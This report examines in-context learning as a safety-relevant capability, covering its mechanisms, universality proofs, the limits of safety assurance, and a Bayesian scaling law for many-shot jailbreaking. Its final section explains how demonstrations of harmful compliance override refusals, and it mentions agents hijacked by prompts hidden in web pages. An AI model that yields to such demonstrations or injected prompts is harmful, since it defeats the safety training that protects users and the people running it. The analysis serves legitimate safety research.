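# In-context learning as a safety-relevant capability of language models

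## What in-context learning is and what makes a capability relevant to safety

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task, or improve at one, from the text it receives, with no change to the model itself. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) brought it to wide attention with GPT-3, a model from OpenAI. Until then, developers usually had to retrain a model on thousands of examples for it to do a particular task well. GPT-3 could often do a task after being given a handful of examples before the question.

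Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, illustrate the ability with countries and capitals. In simplified form, their text runs:

> Japan: Tokyo
> Chile: Santiago
> France: Paris
> Egypt:

A capable model continues with "Cairo". The text contains no explicit rule, so the model has to infer what the three complete lines have in common and apply it to the fourth. Each complete line is a demonstration, a worked example that pairs a request with a reply.

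The example also raises a question that applies to in-context learning generally, which is whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training. Here the model had already learned in training that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, and the demonstrations only showed which of its many skills to use. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave the general question open. One way to distinguish the two possibilities is to make the demonstrations contradict what the model learned in training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes such an experiment on eight collections of texts sorted by sentiment or topic, with the labels reversed so that, for example, cheerful texts are labelled "negative". Given a cheerful text, a model that relies on memorised patterns still answers "positive", while one that learns from the demonstrations answers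 "negative". On film reviews, small models followed the memorised pattern and large ones often followed the demonstrations.

### Prompts, weights and the stages of training

The prompt is everything a model receives before it writes its next words. It includes the user's request and, in many products, standing instructions from the company that runs the service, earlier parts of the conversation, and pasted documents. The weights are the numbers, 175 billion of them in GPT-3, that determine how the model continues a prompt. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them, so if the user deletes the three capitals and starts a new prompt, no trace of them remains in the model.

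Developers usually train a model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good replies, and preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of reply that raters prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or avoid harmful behaviour.

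Language models acquire the ability to learn in context from demonstrations during pretraining. Brown and colleagues describe an outer loop, in which training adjusts the model's weights over a vast range of texts, and an inner loop, in which the trained model adapts to its prompt. They call the inner loop "in-context learning". Safety training therefore starts with a model that can already learn from examples in its prompt.

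Prompts are usually named by the number of demonstrations they contain. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstrations, a few-shot prompt has a handful, and a many-shot prompt has dozens to hundreds. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few. Its prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words), which left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations in most tasks. Later models accept far longer prompts.

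### How it differs from fine-tuning, instructions and look-up

In-context learning contrasts most clearly with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, typically using thousands of labelled examples or more, and affects every later conversation. In-context learning lasts only as long as the material stays in the prompt, and it requires no access to the weights. Anyone who can add text to the prompt can cause it, including ordinary users and, if the model reads web pages, the people who write them.

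The two kinds of learning can also conflict. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives examples with invented names. In one, the prompt states that Cxx1h lives in Kjheergg and then asks where Cxx1h lives. The base model answers Kjheergg, but a fine-tuned version answers Kxxh, apparently from its weights.

Researchers disagree about whether following a written instruction counts as in-context learning. Brown and colleagues included it, and their prompts specify a task with an instruction, demonstrations, or both. Much of the later work narrowed the term. *When Context Sticks* (2026), for instance, defines in-context learning as learning a task from a few demonstrations. By contrast, *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) treats the few-shot case as a small part of a wide range that also includes instructions, role-play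 and explanations.

To look for an answer inside the models, Davidson and colleagues recorded the average output of each attention head (a small component that carries information from earlier words to later ones) on prompts where the model succeeds. They then ran the model on uninformative prompts, for example with the answers shuffled among the questions, replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. A "function vector", a compact internal signal for the task, is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 heads that raised it most. Vectors extracted from written instructions raised accuracy on prompts with no instruction from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had only 7 heads in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and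 only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones.

A model therefore uses partly different mechanisms for the same task depending on how the prompt conveys it. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a single monitor for every form of task inference would be difficult to build. They also found that instruction vectors work much better in post-trained models, whereas the response to demonstrations is already present in base models. All of these results come from small models and simple tasks with short answers. They are a reason to be cautious about applying findings on demonstrations to instructions, but they do not establish that learning from demonstrations and following instructions are separate abilities.

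Looking up a fact in a long document is the third neighbour. The formal criterion of Lampinen and colleagues is wide enough to admit it. A task calls for in-context learning, on their account, whenever the best possible predictor does better with the earlier part of the sequence than without it:

> E[L(π*(o₁, …, oₜ))] < E[L(π*(oₜ, t))]

Here L is the loss, a measure of error; o₁ to oₜ are the observations up to step t; π* is the best predictor given the information available to it; and E is the average over many sequences. Repeating an item from earlier in the text satisfies the inequality, so Lampinen and colleagues count simple memory as a minimal form of in-context learning.

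Other researchers set a stricter standard for learning from context. In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 1,899 tasks around material that could not have appeared in models' training data, such as the legal system of a fictional country. The model must find the relevant material and apply it to new cases. The one model they tested without the material solved under 1% of the tasks. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models tested with it in early 2026, solved 23.7%. Later models may score higher, and the marking is strict. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page explains that a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every marking criterion. The more durable result is the gap between reading material and learning from it. *Context-CoT* (2026) likewise argues that skill with long documents and instructions is necessary but far from sufficient for learning from context.

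Dou and colleagues use "in-context learning" only for the simple few-shot case and call their own subject "context learning". *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) defines in-context learning more broadly, as the ability to learn a new task, or to improve at a known one, from information in the prompt without any update to the weights. The broader definition is better suited to questions of safety because a shift towards harmful behaviour matters equally whether examples, rules or a manual produced it. Under this definition, plain look-up is a component of in-context learning and a weak case of it.

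### Two boundary cases

A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation with its model. If the prompt contains rules but no examples, using it is not in-context learning under the demonstrations-only definition, but it is under the definitions of Brown, Lampinen and Anwar. A more useful distinction is how much the model has to learn from the rules. A rule such as "reply politely" mostly selects behaviour that post-training has already instilled, so the model learns very little from it. By contrast, one context in CL-bench consists of documentation for an invented drone-delivery system, with modules for navigation, payload and safety, and the model has to turn operators' requests into strict pseudocode for that system. No model could do this without learning the system's rules from the prompt. Following rules in a system prompt therefore counts as in-context learning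 to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on content its weights did not supply.

The other case is an agent, a model that pursues a goal through a series of actions. Its prompt accumulates a log of those actions, which nobody wrote to teach it anything. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns against treating every such history as something to learn from, because an agent that retrieves a file name from its log has remembered and used a fact, whereas feedback that improves its later decisions comes closer to learning.

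Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) measured that difference in *Continual Learning Bench*. An agent works through a sequence of related jobs, such as 120 hands of poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, first with its history kept and then with it wiped after every job. The difference in reward between the two runs is the "gain". On Snorkel AI's public *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning had an average gain of 0.241 on a normalised scale, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 0.036. Asawa and colleagues also found that plain in-context learning outperformed systems built specifically to manage memory.

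By this measure, an agent's log can be a source of in-context learning. But gain counts only improvement, and a log can also make an agent worse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) found that models without a reasoning step made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. A definition meant for safety therefore has to cover changes in both directions.

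### Alignment, safety, assurance and capability

Anwar and colleagues distinguish between alignment, safety and assurance, which many writers use interchangeably. A system is aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some person intends, and they take that person to be the developer. An aligned system can still fail because it lacks the ability to succeed. A system is safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. This definition covers how people deploy and use the system as well as its technical properties, but excludes intentional harm. Alignment does not guarantee safety, since a developer may intend something dangerous. Assurance is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, from behavioural tests to a scientific understanding of how the system works.

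"Capability" has no comparable definition. Researchers mostly infer a capability from success on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test questions, but Anwar and colleagues point out that different selections of questions have led to opposite conclusions about the same ability. They sketch some alternatives, one of which is to say that model *f* has capability *g* over a set of inputs *A* if *f* behaves approximately like *g* throughout *A*, as a calculator adds correctly for all integers in its range. A capability could also be a computation inside the network, present whether or not it is active, or a statistical factor that explains why some models do better than others across many tests, much as psychologists treat human abilities.

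The choice affects what a claim about in-context learning means. On the domain view, the claim is about the range of prompts over which a model picks up whatever rule the context contains. On the internal view, the attention heads that Davidson and colleagues located would be part of the evidence, even if safety training had taught the model not to act on certain demonstrations. A model could therefore have the capability on one view but not the other, which is a problem for a developer who wants to certify that a dangerous ability is absent.

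### Three senses of "safety-relevant"

A capability may be relevant to safety as a hazard, meaning that it makes harm more likely or more severe. Anwar and colleagues raise the possibility that in-context learning could bypass safeguards or enable dangerous skills that the model did not show before.

A capability may also be relevant to safety because it acts as a safeguard. Some abilities are prerequisites for good behaviour, and Anwar and colleagues name recognising ambiguity and inferring what people want. In-context learning would count as a safeguard if demonstrations of safe replies made a model more resistant to harmful requests.

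Finally, a capability can be relevant to safety because it limits what tests and training can establish, regardless of any harm it does or prevents. According to Anwar and colleagues, a low benchmark score may mean that the model lacks an ability, that it misunderstood what the tester wanted, or that safety training suppressed the ability without removing it. In-context learning makes test results even harder to interpret, because a model that changes its behaviour with its prompt may act differently on prompts that no tester tried.

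A single ability can be relevant in all of these ways at once, and its effects on safety can conflict. A model that responds more strongly to demonstrations may be easier to corrupt with bad ones as well as easier to protect with good ones.

Every capability is also relevant to safety in a trivial sense, because a more capable system can do more damage if it is misaligned. This is as true of arithmetic and French as it is of in-context learning. A model that is better at arithmetic can help an embezzler falsify accounts more convincingly, but its arithmetic does not affect whether it agrees to help or whether last month's test results still describe its behavior. A capability is relevant in more than the trivial sense when it affects the safeguards themselves or the evidence that they work. Capabilities other than in-context learning, such as the use of software tools, may well meet this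 condition too.

### A working test and why it is hard to run

The senses above suggest a test, which this report proposes itself rather than taking from the works named here. The test is whether the risk from a model would change if its in-context learning became stronger or weaker while its other abilities stayed the same. A rise in risk as in-context learning gets stronger indicates a hazard, and a fall indicates a safeguard. A limit on evidence appears instead as a wider range of risk levels compatible with the same evaluation results. To exclude the trivial sense, the test should count changes in whether a model does what it should not, and ignore changes in how skilfully it does it.

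Researchers have no way to vary *c* alone, because each of the known influences on in-context learning that Anwar and colleagues list also changes something else. Larger models more readily follow the context when it conflicts with their prior knowledge, but that knowledge is also stronger. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, makes the context less likely to override prior knowledge, but it also changes much else about how the model responds. Longer training can weaken in-context learning while the model learns the task in its weights. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) shows this effect in a toy classification problem that a model could solve either from the context or from memory. Accuracy on questions answerable only from the context rose early in training and then slowly declined. An experimenter also can't set *c* simply by choosing an earlier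 or later copy of the same model, because *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* finds that models switch back and forth between memorised patterns and in-context learning during pre-training.

A more direct intervention would require knowing which mechanism to weaken, and researchers disagree about this. Some hold that models run a learning algorithm over the prompt. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Hill and colleagues, whose models had learned to fit straight lines to examples in the prompt. The models failed when the prompts came from a different distribution, which suggests memorisation.

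The other abilities also probably could not stay fixed even in principle, because a model without any ability to learn from context could hardly read. Lampinen and colleagues trace in-context learning to ordinary reading. To work out what "it" means in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a model must carry a relation from one part of the sentence to another, which they regard as a simple relative of few-shot learning.

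However, researchers can vary the context, and that is mostly what they do. The "gain" measure of Asawa and colleagues is the closest practical equivalent of the working test, because it compares the same system with and without its history. But it measures reward, not risk, and removing the history takes away information without changing the system's ability to learn from it. Experiments that add harmful or safe demonstrations to a prompt also leave that ability unchanged. If harmful replies become more frequent as researchers add demonstrations, that is good evidence that the model's behaviour depends on its context, but it doesn't show how much safer a model with the same knowledge and weaker in-context learning would be.

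## The argument that unexplained in-context learning undermines safety assurance

For several years after GPT-3, most writing on in-context learning mentioned safety only in passing. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of attempts to interpret the ability, gives concerns about truthfulness, bias and toxicity as one reason to understand it. Anwar and colleagues gave the link far more weight in 2024. In-context learning is the first of the 18 challenges they call foundational, meaning that assuring the safety of language models would be very difficult without overcoming them. They invite readers to take the challenges in any order, so the list is not a ranking, but they single out in-context learning and reasoning as abilities that are critical to understand.

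*Inference-time*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, later listed the study of runtime rules and examples as a separate agenda. Three of the five papers it gives as outputs investigate how in-context learning works inside a model. The entry also lists the agenda's assumptions, including that alignment is a superficial feature of a model and that models contain no mesa-optimisers, which are internal optimisation processes with objectives of their own. Whether models contain mesa-optimisers depends partly on how in-context learning works, which Anwar and colleagues say nobody yet knows.

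### From an unexplained ability to a safety problem

In its strictest form, the argument that connects this ignorance to safety has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What a model does in deployment depends on its context.
2. Nobody can explain how the context changes what a model does.
3. Therefore nobody can assure what a model will do in deployment.

Anwar and colleagues make a weaker claim, that the black-box nature of in-context learning makes assurance "significantly harder" and that evaluations alone may not be enough. They compare the problem to certifying bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors, which engineers could hardly do without knowing the physics. The strict form of the argument is still worth examining because it shows that the conclusion follows only if assurance requires explanation.

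There is little doubt that a language model's behaviour depends on its context. Developers use examples to direct models and build agents, and attackers use them to get around safety training. But this dependence alone does not prevent assurance. People rely on calculators, whose output depends entirely on their input, because the same rule applies to every input. A language model's context, however, can change which rule it follows, and its performance can also vary where a person's would not. Anwar and colleagues cite a counting task on which GPT-4 was much less accurate when the answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100.

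The degree of dependence varies with the deployment. A bank that uses a model only to sort its own transaction codes through a fixed template controls nearly everything the model reads, while a company whose agent browses the web controls very little of what the agent reads. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to the agent.

The premise that nobody can explain the effect of context is harder to judge, because an effect can be partly explained. In *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, Mao, Liu and colleagues still describe the mechanism as unclear. But there are several partial explanations, and they have different implications for safety.

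### Recognising a task the model already knows

One account holds that demonstrations only ever select a task the model learned in pre-training, as in the capitals example in the previous section. The three lines about Japan, Chile and France fit two tasks equally well, naming the capital and naming the largest city. A fourth line, "Australia: Canberra", would rule out the largest city. A scaling law built on this account predicts how quickly the model's behaviour changes as the number of demonstrations grows.

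If this is all that happens, training limits what a prompt can bring out. A developer could then reduce risk by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, and an auditor could in principle list the behaviours to test. But safety training may still fail, because a model that has learned to refuse may retain the harmful behaviour, and the right demonstrations could bring it out.

Anwar and colleagues point out that the account covers learning from demonstrations but does not explain how models learn from interactive feedback, learn several tasks in sequence within one prompt, or learn to reason about problems unlike those in their training. Some versions also assume that text comes from a much simpler process than the one that produces real language.

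In one apparent counterexample, Google's Gemini 1.5 used instructional material in its prompt to learn to translate English into Kalamang. Kalamang has only one published grammar book, so the model could hardly have been recognising a language it already knew. But Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, cites later work showing that models make little effective use of the grammar explanations and rely instead on the pairs of translated sentences. Gemini therefore took new content from its context, but probably without learning the grammar rules.

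### Learned gradient descent and mesa-optimisation

A rival account is that the model runs a learning algorithm while it processes the prompt. The usual candidate is gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. It measures the current error and changes the network's adjustable numbers slightly to reduce that error.

Suppose a prompt gives the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and then asks about 3. A learner that assumes a rule of the form y = wx can start at w = 0 and repeat the following step:

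> w ← w + η Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the example inputs and answers, and η is the step size. With η = 0.1, w moves from 0 to 1, then to 1.5 and 1.75. The prediction for the input 3 rises from 3 to 4.5 and then 5.25, approaching the correct answer of 6.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out steps like these without changing its weights. After one step from zero, the prediction for a new input x is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx), a sum of the example answers, each weighted by the product of its input and the new one. Attention layers also compute sums of stored values weighted by a comparison with the current input, so a suitably built layer can perform the step, and additional layers can perform more. According to Anwar and colleagues, Bai and colleagues proved that a transformer with 2L layers can simulate L steps of gradient descent on a small neural network.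 Bai and colleagues also showed that a single transformer can choose between learning algorithms according to the prompt.

In-context learning of this kind is a form of mesa-optimisation, which worries safety researchers because the learned objective might differ from the one the developer intended. If a model can learn this way, its training also doesn't limit it to a fixed set of tasks, and an audit of the training data would miss whatever the model learned from its prompt.

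However, the optimisation in these experiments is limited to fitting the examples in the prompt, and it does not persist after the prompt ends. A model's ability to minimise error on a line of best fit does not imply that it has goals about the world, and showing that such goals can arise in the same way would take separate evidence. Anwar and colleagues identify the range of objectives that transformers can optimise internally as a key unknown. Most of the evidence comes from small models trained on simple statistical problems, and researchers disagree about the algorithm even there. Some results on fitting straight lines suggest gradient descent, while others suggest a faster procedure related to Newton's method.

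### Task representations in attention heads

A third body of work looks for the model components that carry out in-context learning, whichever general description of it proves best. Todd and colleagues and, independently, Hendel and colleagues discovered the function vectors described in the previous section and found that adding one to a model's computation makes the model perform the corresponding task with no demonstrations in the prompt. Anwar and colleagues count this work as support for task recognition.

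An older proposal gave the main role to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two proposals in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both functions and took the top 2% for each. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the other five.

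Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads by replacing their output with its average across tasks, and measured accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations. In their first tests, removing either kind of head lowered accuracy. But induction and function-vector scores are correlated, so some of the induction heads they removed also carried function vectors. When they removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell about as much as when they removed heads at random. Removing function-vector heads but keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop, and the difference between the two effects was greater in larger models. Many heads began as induction heads early in training and later became function-vector heads, but none changed in the opposite direction.

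If a small group of heads encodes the task, a developer might be able to read what a model has inferred from its prompt before it writes anything. A monitor could then check the inferred task on every prompt, including those no tester had tried, which would provide a new kind of evidence about deployment. But a developer who had relied on the earlier research would have monitored the wrong heads. That research concentrated on small models, and in the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, the two kinds of head matter about equally. Frontier models have far more than 7 billion parameters, so the mechanism could change again between the models whose internals researchers can study and the ones that people use. Disabling the heads to prevent harmful in-context learning also weakens harmless in-context learning.

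### Whether a prompt can produce any behaviour

Researchers have also asked what a prompt could make a model do, regardless of how the model does it. Anwar and colleagues point out that if every possible behaviour has a prompt that produces it, it may be impossible to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved a result of this kind in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*. In the thesis that includes it, Petrov writes that he had set out to prove the opposite. His early work showed that a prompt cannot change the relative attention a layer gives to different parts of the user's input, and can only add a fixed bias to the layer's output. He expected this to lead to a firm limit on prompting, but he could not find two functions that the same transformer was unable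 to imitate under different prompts.

The property he ended up proving, universal in-context approximation, has the following form:

> There are weights θ such that, for every function f in a class and every error ε > 0, some prompt p makes |M(θ, p, x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for all inputs x.

M is the model's output. The order of the terms matters because one set of weights must work for every function and every level of precision, and only the prompt may change. An earlier proof by Wang and colleagues required a larger model for each gain in precision, and that model in effect stored every possible function in its weights.

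The construction by Petrov and colleagues works like estimating the temperature in a village from nearby weather stations. Each element of the prompt stores a location pₖ and the value of the target function there. A single attention head compares the input x with every location and returns a weighted average:

> f(x) ≈ Σ exp(λ⟨x, pₖ⟩) f(pₖ) / Σ exp(λ⟨x, pₖ⟩)

The term ⟨x, pₖ⟩ measures how closely the input matches a location, and λ controls how strongly the nearest locations dominate the average. With enough locations, the average can approximate any continuous function on the surface of a sphere as closely as desired. The proof uses prompts made of vectors inserted directly into the network. Petrov argues that sequences of ordinary tokens could encode these vectors, so the result may extend to written prompts.

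The theorem establishes that some transformer has this property, but a developer assessing safety needs to know whether a particular trained model has it. Petrov chose that transformer's weights by hand and considers them unlikely to arise from training on real data. The proof also assumes unlimited numerical precision and inputs of unlimited size, which real models lack.

The prompts are also impractically long. The bound on their length grows as ε to the power −(10 + 14m + 4m²), where ε is the permitted error and m is the dimension of the sphere, which must be at least 8. At m = 8 the exponent is −378, so halving ε multiplies the bound by more than 10¹¹³. Petrov notes that a tighter bound may exist, but suspects that even the best pre-trained models fall short of strict universality.

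Another objection would hold even if real models were universal. In the proof, the prompt fully specifies the target function, and someone who already has such a specification for a harmful function does not need the model to compute it. By this reasoning, prompts are more worrying when they combine new information with knowledge already in the weights, which the theorem does not cover.

Petrov allows an exception for agents. An attacker who hides a long prompt in a web page may want the agent's access to accounts and files rather than the answer to a calculation. Such a prompt could replace the agent's behaviour entirely instead of just giving it a different instruction. An attacker also needs far less than strict universality, because a model would be dangerous even if prompts could steer it into only a few dozen harmful behaviours.

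### Measurement without mechanism

None of these accounts yet allows a developer to predict how an arbitrary prompt will change a frontier model's behavior. But the strict argument does not show that assurance requires such an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts, because experience had shown what it does. Developers could similarly test a model on many prompts and rely on the results. Anwar and colleagues define assurance broadly enough to support this reply.

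The reply succeeds for claims about averages. If a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from real use and finds no harmful replies, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.03%, whatever the mechanism. This is useful evidence, although a service with a million conversations a day could produce 300 harmful replies daily at that rate.

The calculation holds only while future prompts resemble the sample. Unlike patients taking aspirin, attackers search for cases that the tests missed. Ordinary use also changes as context windows get longer and agents accumulate histories, though a developer can repeat the tests to keep up with gradual changes. To show that no possible prompt will produce a harmful response, however, the developer needs some basis for extending the results from the sample to prompts outside it.

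Such a connection need not fully explain the mechanism. Anwar and colleagues propose research into mathematical methods that extend test results to untested inputs, for example by proving that a model's output cannot change much within some region around each tested input. The counting example suggests why these methods would be hard to apply to language models, whose performance can change sharply between inputs that look alike to a person.

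Researchers can also mismeasure in-context learning when they don't know what they are measuring. Much of the case for induction heads rested on a score for in-context learning that compares a model's prediction error at the 50th token of a text with its error at the 500th. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this score more than removing function-vector heads did, while removing function-vector heads had the larger effect on accuracy at tasks learned from demonstrations. The score and the accuracy test measured different abilities, though both were called in-context learning. Researchers who used the score in a safety evaluation could have concluded that a model learned little from demonstrations when it learned a great deal.

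Explanation would not be sufficient for assurance either. With a complete theory of in-context learning, a developer could predict what each prompt does, but not which prompts people will write. The developer would still need tests, monitoring and limits on what enters the context. Where those limits are tight, as with the bank's fixed template, they may provide most of the assurance without any theory. The strict conclusion is therefore false as a general claim, but a weaker one is well supported: when outsiders can write part of a model's context, tests alone cannot establish that the model will never behave in a given harmful way.

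### Does research on in-context learning make matters worse?

A different argument is that most research on in-context learning increases risk, even if nobody involved intends it. Most of this work tries to strengthen in-context learning or to extend it to new uses, such as writing code, controlling robots and interpreting images, and little of it makes models better aligned. The argument assumes that more capable models are harder to align and do more damage when misaligned.

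This plausibly describes where the effort went in the first years after 2020, but it is a weak argument about in-context learning in particular, because it relies on the trivial sense in which every capability is relevant to safety. The number of papers is also a poor measure of their effects, since one paper that explained how demonstrations override safety training could matter more than a hundred that raised benchmark scores.

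Proponents also concede that stronger in-context learning would improve alignment methods that work through the context, and they consider most research on interpretability and capability evaluation beneficial. So whether the research does harm overall depends on how much developers gain from good demonstrations compared with how much attackers gain from bad ones, and classifying papers cannot settle that.

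### Eight research questions and what has moved

Anwar and colleagues close their discussion with eight questions, which in shortened form are:

1. Can pattern-matching or mesa-optimisation explain the full range of in-context learning?
2. How does in-context learning resemble and differ from established kinds of machine learning, given that models also learn in context from feedback, explanations and reasoning?
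3. Which learning algorithms can transformers run in context?
4. Which simplified settings are tractable and still resemble real language closely enough to be informative?
5. How far are different architectures universal approximators in context, what can real models learn this way, and how do training data and objectives affect it?
6. Can interpretability research produce a general understanding of in-context learning, including why it varies with the task, the prompt style and the architecture?
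7. Which properties of large text collections cause in-context learning to emerge?
8. How do the stages of pre-training and fine-tuning affect in-context learning, and can developers use that knowledge to strengthen or weaken it?

Theoretical work on universal approximation has advanced considerably since 2024, when Anwar and colleagues knew of almost no research on architectures without attention. Petrov and his co-authors have extended the result to recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time and compress it into a fixed-size memory. Petrov wrote a small programming language whose programs compile into the weights of such a network. One program treats the prompt as a table of questions and answers and copies out the answer that matches the query. It works on discrete tokens, a case that the 2025 review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* describes as unexplored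 for prompting. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves a stronger result for transformers, that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function given the right prompt.

Two of the reasons for doubting that such results apply to real models have weakened. One was the length of the prompts. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that replacing one activation function (the simple non-linear operation inside a layer) greatly reduces the upper bound on prompt length, at least for a purpose-built eight-layer network. The astronomical bounds may therefore reflect particular proofs more than any property of prompting.

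The other reason was the need for hand-picked weights, which Hsu and Lai (2026) removed for a network with a single attention layer in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*. They set the weights at random, without training, and showed how to calculate a prompt that makes almost any such network approximate a given function, provided the function is reasonably smooth. The error shrinks roughly as n to the power −2α/(2α + d), where n is the length of the prompt, α describes the smoothness of the function and d is the dimension of the surface on which it is defined. With α = 1 and d = 8, halving this error takes a prompt about 32 times as long, which is at least practical. Hsu and Lai bound the error under different assumptions from Petrov, so the figures are not directly comparable.

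This result can be read as weakening the case that no model can be made safe, although at first it seems to strengthen it. If an untrained network with random weights is universal in this sense, then universality cannot be what distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one. The random network has learned nothing, so everything it appears to do comes from the prompt, as Petrov's objection about full specifications would suggest. The prompts are again vectors, not words, and Hsu and Lai calculate each one from the network's exact weights. A user could insert such vectors into their own copy of an open model but not through a chat window.

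Progress in interpretability research has been more practical. Besides the comparison by Yin and Steinhardt, *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports "symbolic induction heads", which continue a pattern of abstract variables instead of literal words. These heads sit in the middle layers, attend mainly to the last item of each example, and play a causal role in tasks about relations. Their output can be treated as a function vector. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes "concept induction heads", which copy whole concepts that span several tokens. Separate groups have found similar components by different methods, which makes it less likely that function vectors are a by-product of one technique. Like earlier case studies, such as the discovery of heads that copy false information from demonstrations, these findings still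 cover only particular kinds of task. A general account would have to explain how such heads work together on a long, mixed prompt.

The list of algorithms that transformers can run has also grown. Besides gradient descent, Hsu and Lai cite recent constructions for polynomial and spline regression, which fit curves to data, and for kernel methods, which average over similar examples. These results show what transformers can do with suitable weights, but they do not identify the algorithm that a trained language model uses, so they do not help resolve the dispute between pattern-matching and mesa-optimisation.

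The most directly useful question for safety is whether developers could adjust the strength of in-context learning. Training choices affect it, but each choice known to do so also changes something else about the model, as the previous section explained. Anwar and colleagues hope that finer control would reduce the risks from models that learn strongly in context.

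## Why examples can bring back behaviour that training suppressed

In 2024 Anil and colleagues found that many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can weaken a model's refusals, and that the effect grows predictably with the number of examples. The effect appeared in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, so Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, treat it as a general property of large language models with long context windows. Safety training had evidently suppressed the behaviour without removing the models' ability to produce it.

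Training may only have made the behaviour less likely initially, in which case enough demonstrations will always bring it back. Or it may also have made the behaviour harder to learn from demonstrations. The difference matters a great deal to developers. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formula that distinguishes these possibilities, with terms that researchers can estimate from a model's outputs.

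### From Bayes' theorem to a scaling law

The formula builds on the task-recognition account from the previous section and treats each demonstration as evidence about which known task the model faces. Before the model reads any demonstrations, each task T has a prior probability ρ(T). Once it has read a prompt D, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior:

> p(T | D) = p(D | T) ρ(T) / Σ p(D | T′) ρ(T′)

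The sum runs over all the tasks T′, and p(D | T) is the probability of the prompt if T is the right task. Arora and colleagues assume that the demonstrations are independent and, to keep the algebra simple, identical. If each has probability P(T) under task T, then n of them have probability P(T)ⁿ. The model's prediction for the next example is an average over the tasks, weighted by the posterior:

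> p(next | D) = Σ P(T)^(n+1) ρ(T) / Σ P(T)^n ρ(T)

Two changes make this usable on real models. Arora and colleagues treat all the tasks other than the demonstrated one as a single alternative, which leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. They also multiply n by an efficiency term K, because a demonstration can run to many tokens and some demonstrations are more informative than others. The result is their scaling law:

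> p(n) = [(P⁺)^(Kn+1) ρ⁺ + (P⁻)^(Kn+1) ρ⁻] / [(P⁺)^(Kn) ρ⁺ + (P⁻)^(Kn) ρ⁻]

P⁺ is the probability of a demonstration under the task it illustrates, and P⁻ is its probability under the alternative. The priors of the two are ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. The law is easier to read as a statement about odds:

> odds after n demonstrations = (ρ⁺ / ρ⁻) × (P⁺ / P⁻)^(Kn)

Lowering the prior divides the odds once, whereas every new demonstration multiplies them again.

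For example, a developer might train a model to stop answering in rhyme. If a rhyming demonstration has probability 0.9 under the task "answer in rhyme" and 0.3 under "answer in prose", and K is 1, each demonstration triples the odds of rhyme. If training has cut the prior of rhyme to 0.01, the odds start at 1 to 99 and become even after about 4.2 demonstrations (the logarithm of 99 divided by the logarithm of 3). If much harder training cuts the prior to 0.0001, the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and become even after about 8.4. Cutting the prior by another factor of a hundred therefore adds only about four demonstrations to the number needed. After twelve demonstrations, the posterior probability of rhyme is above 98% in both cases.

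The small numbers depend on the values chosen. With K at 0.05, the odds become even after about 84 and 168 demonstrations, which is a more useful margin. But the second figure is still only twice the first, and a user with a long enough context window can supply either number of demonstrations.

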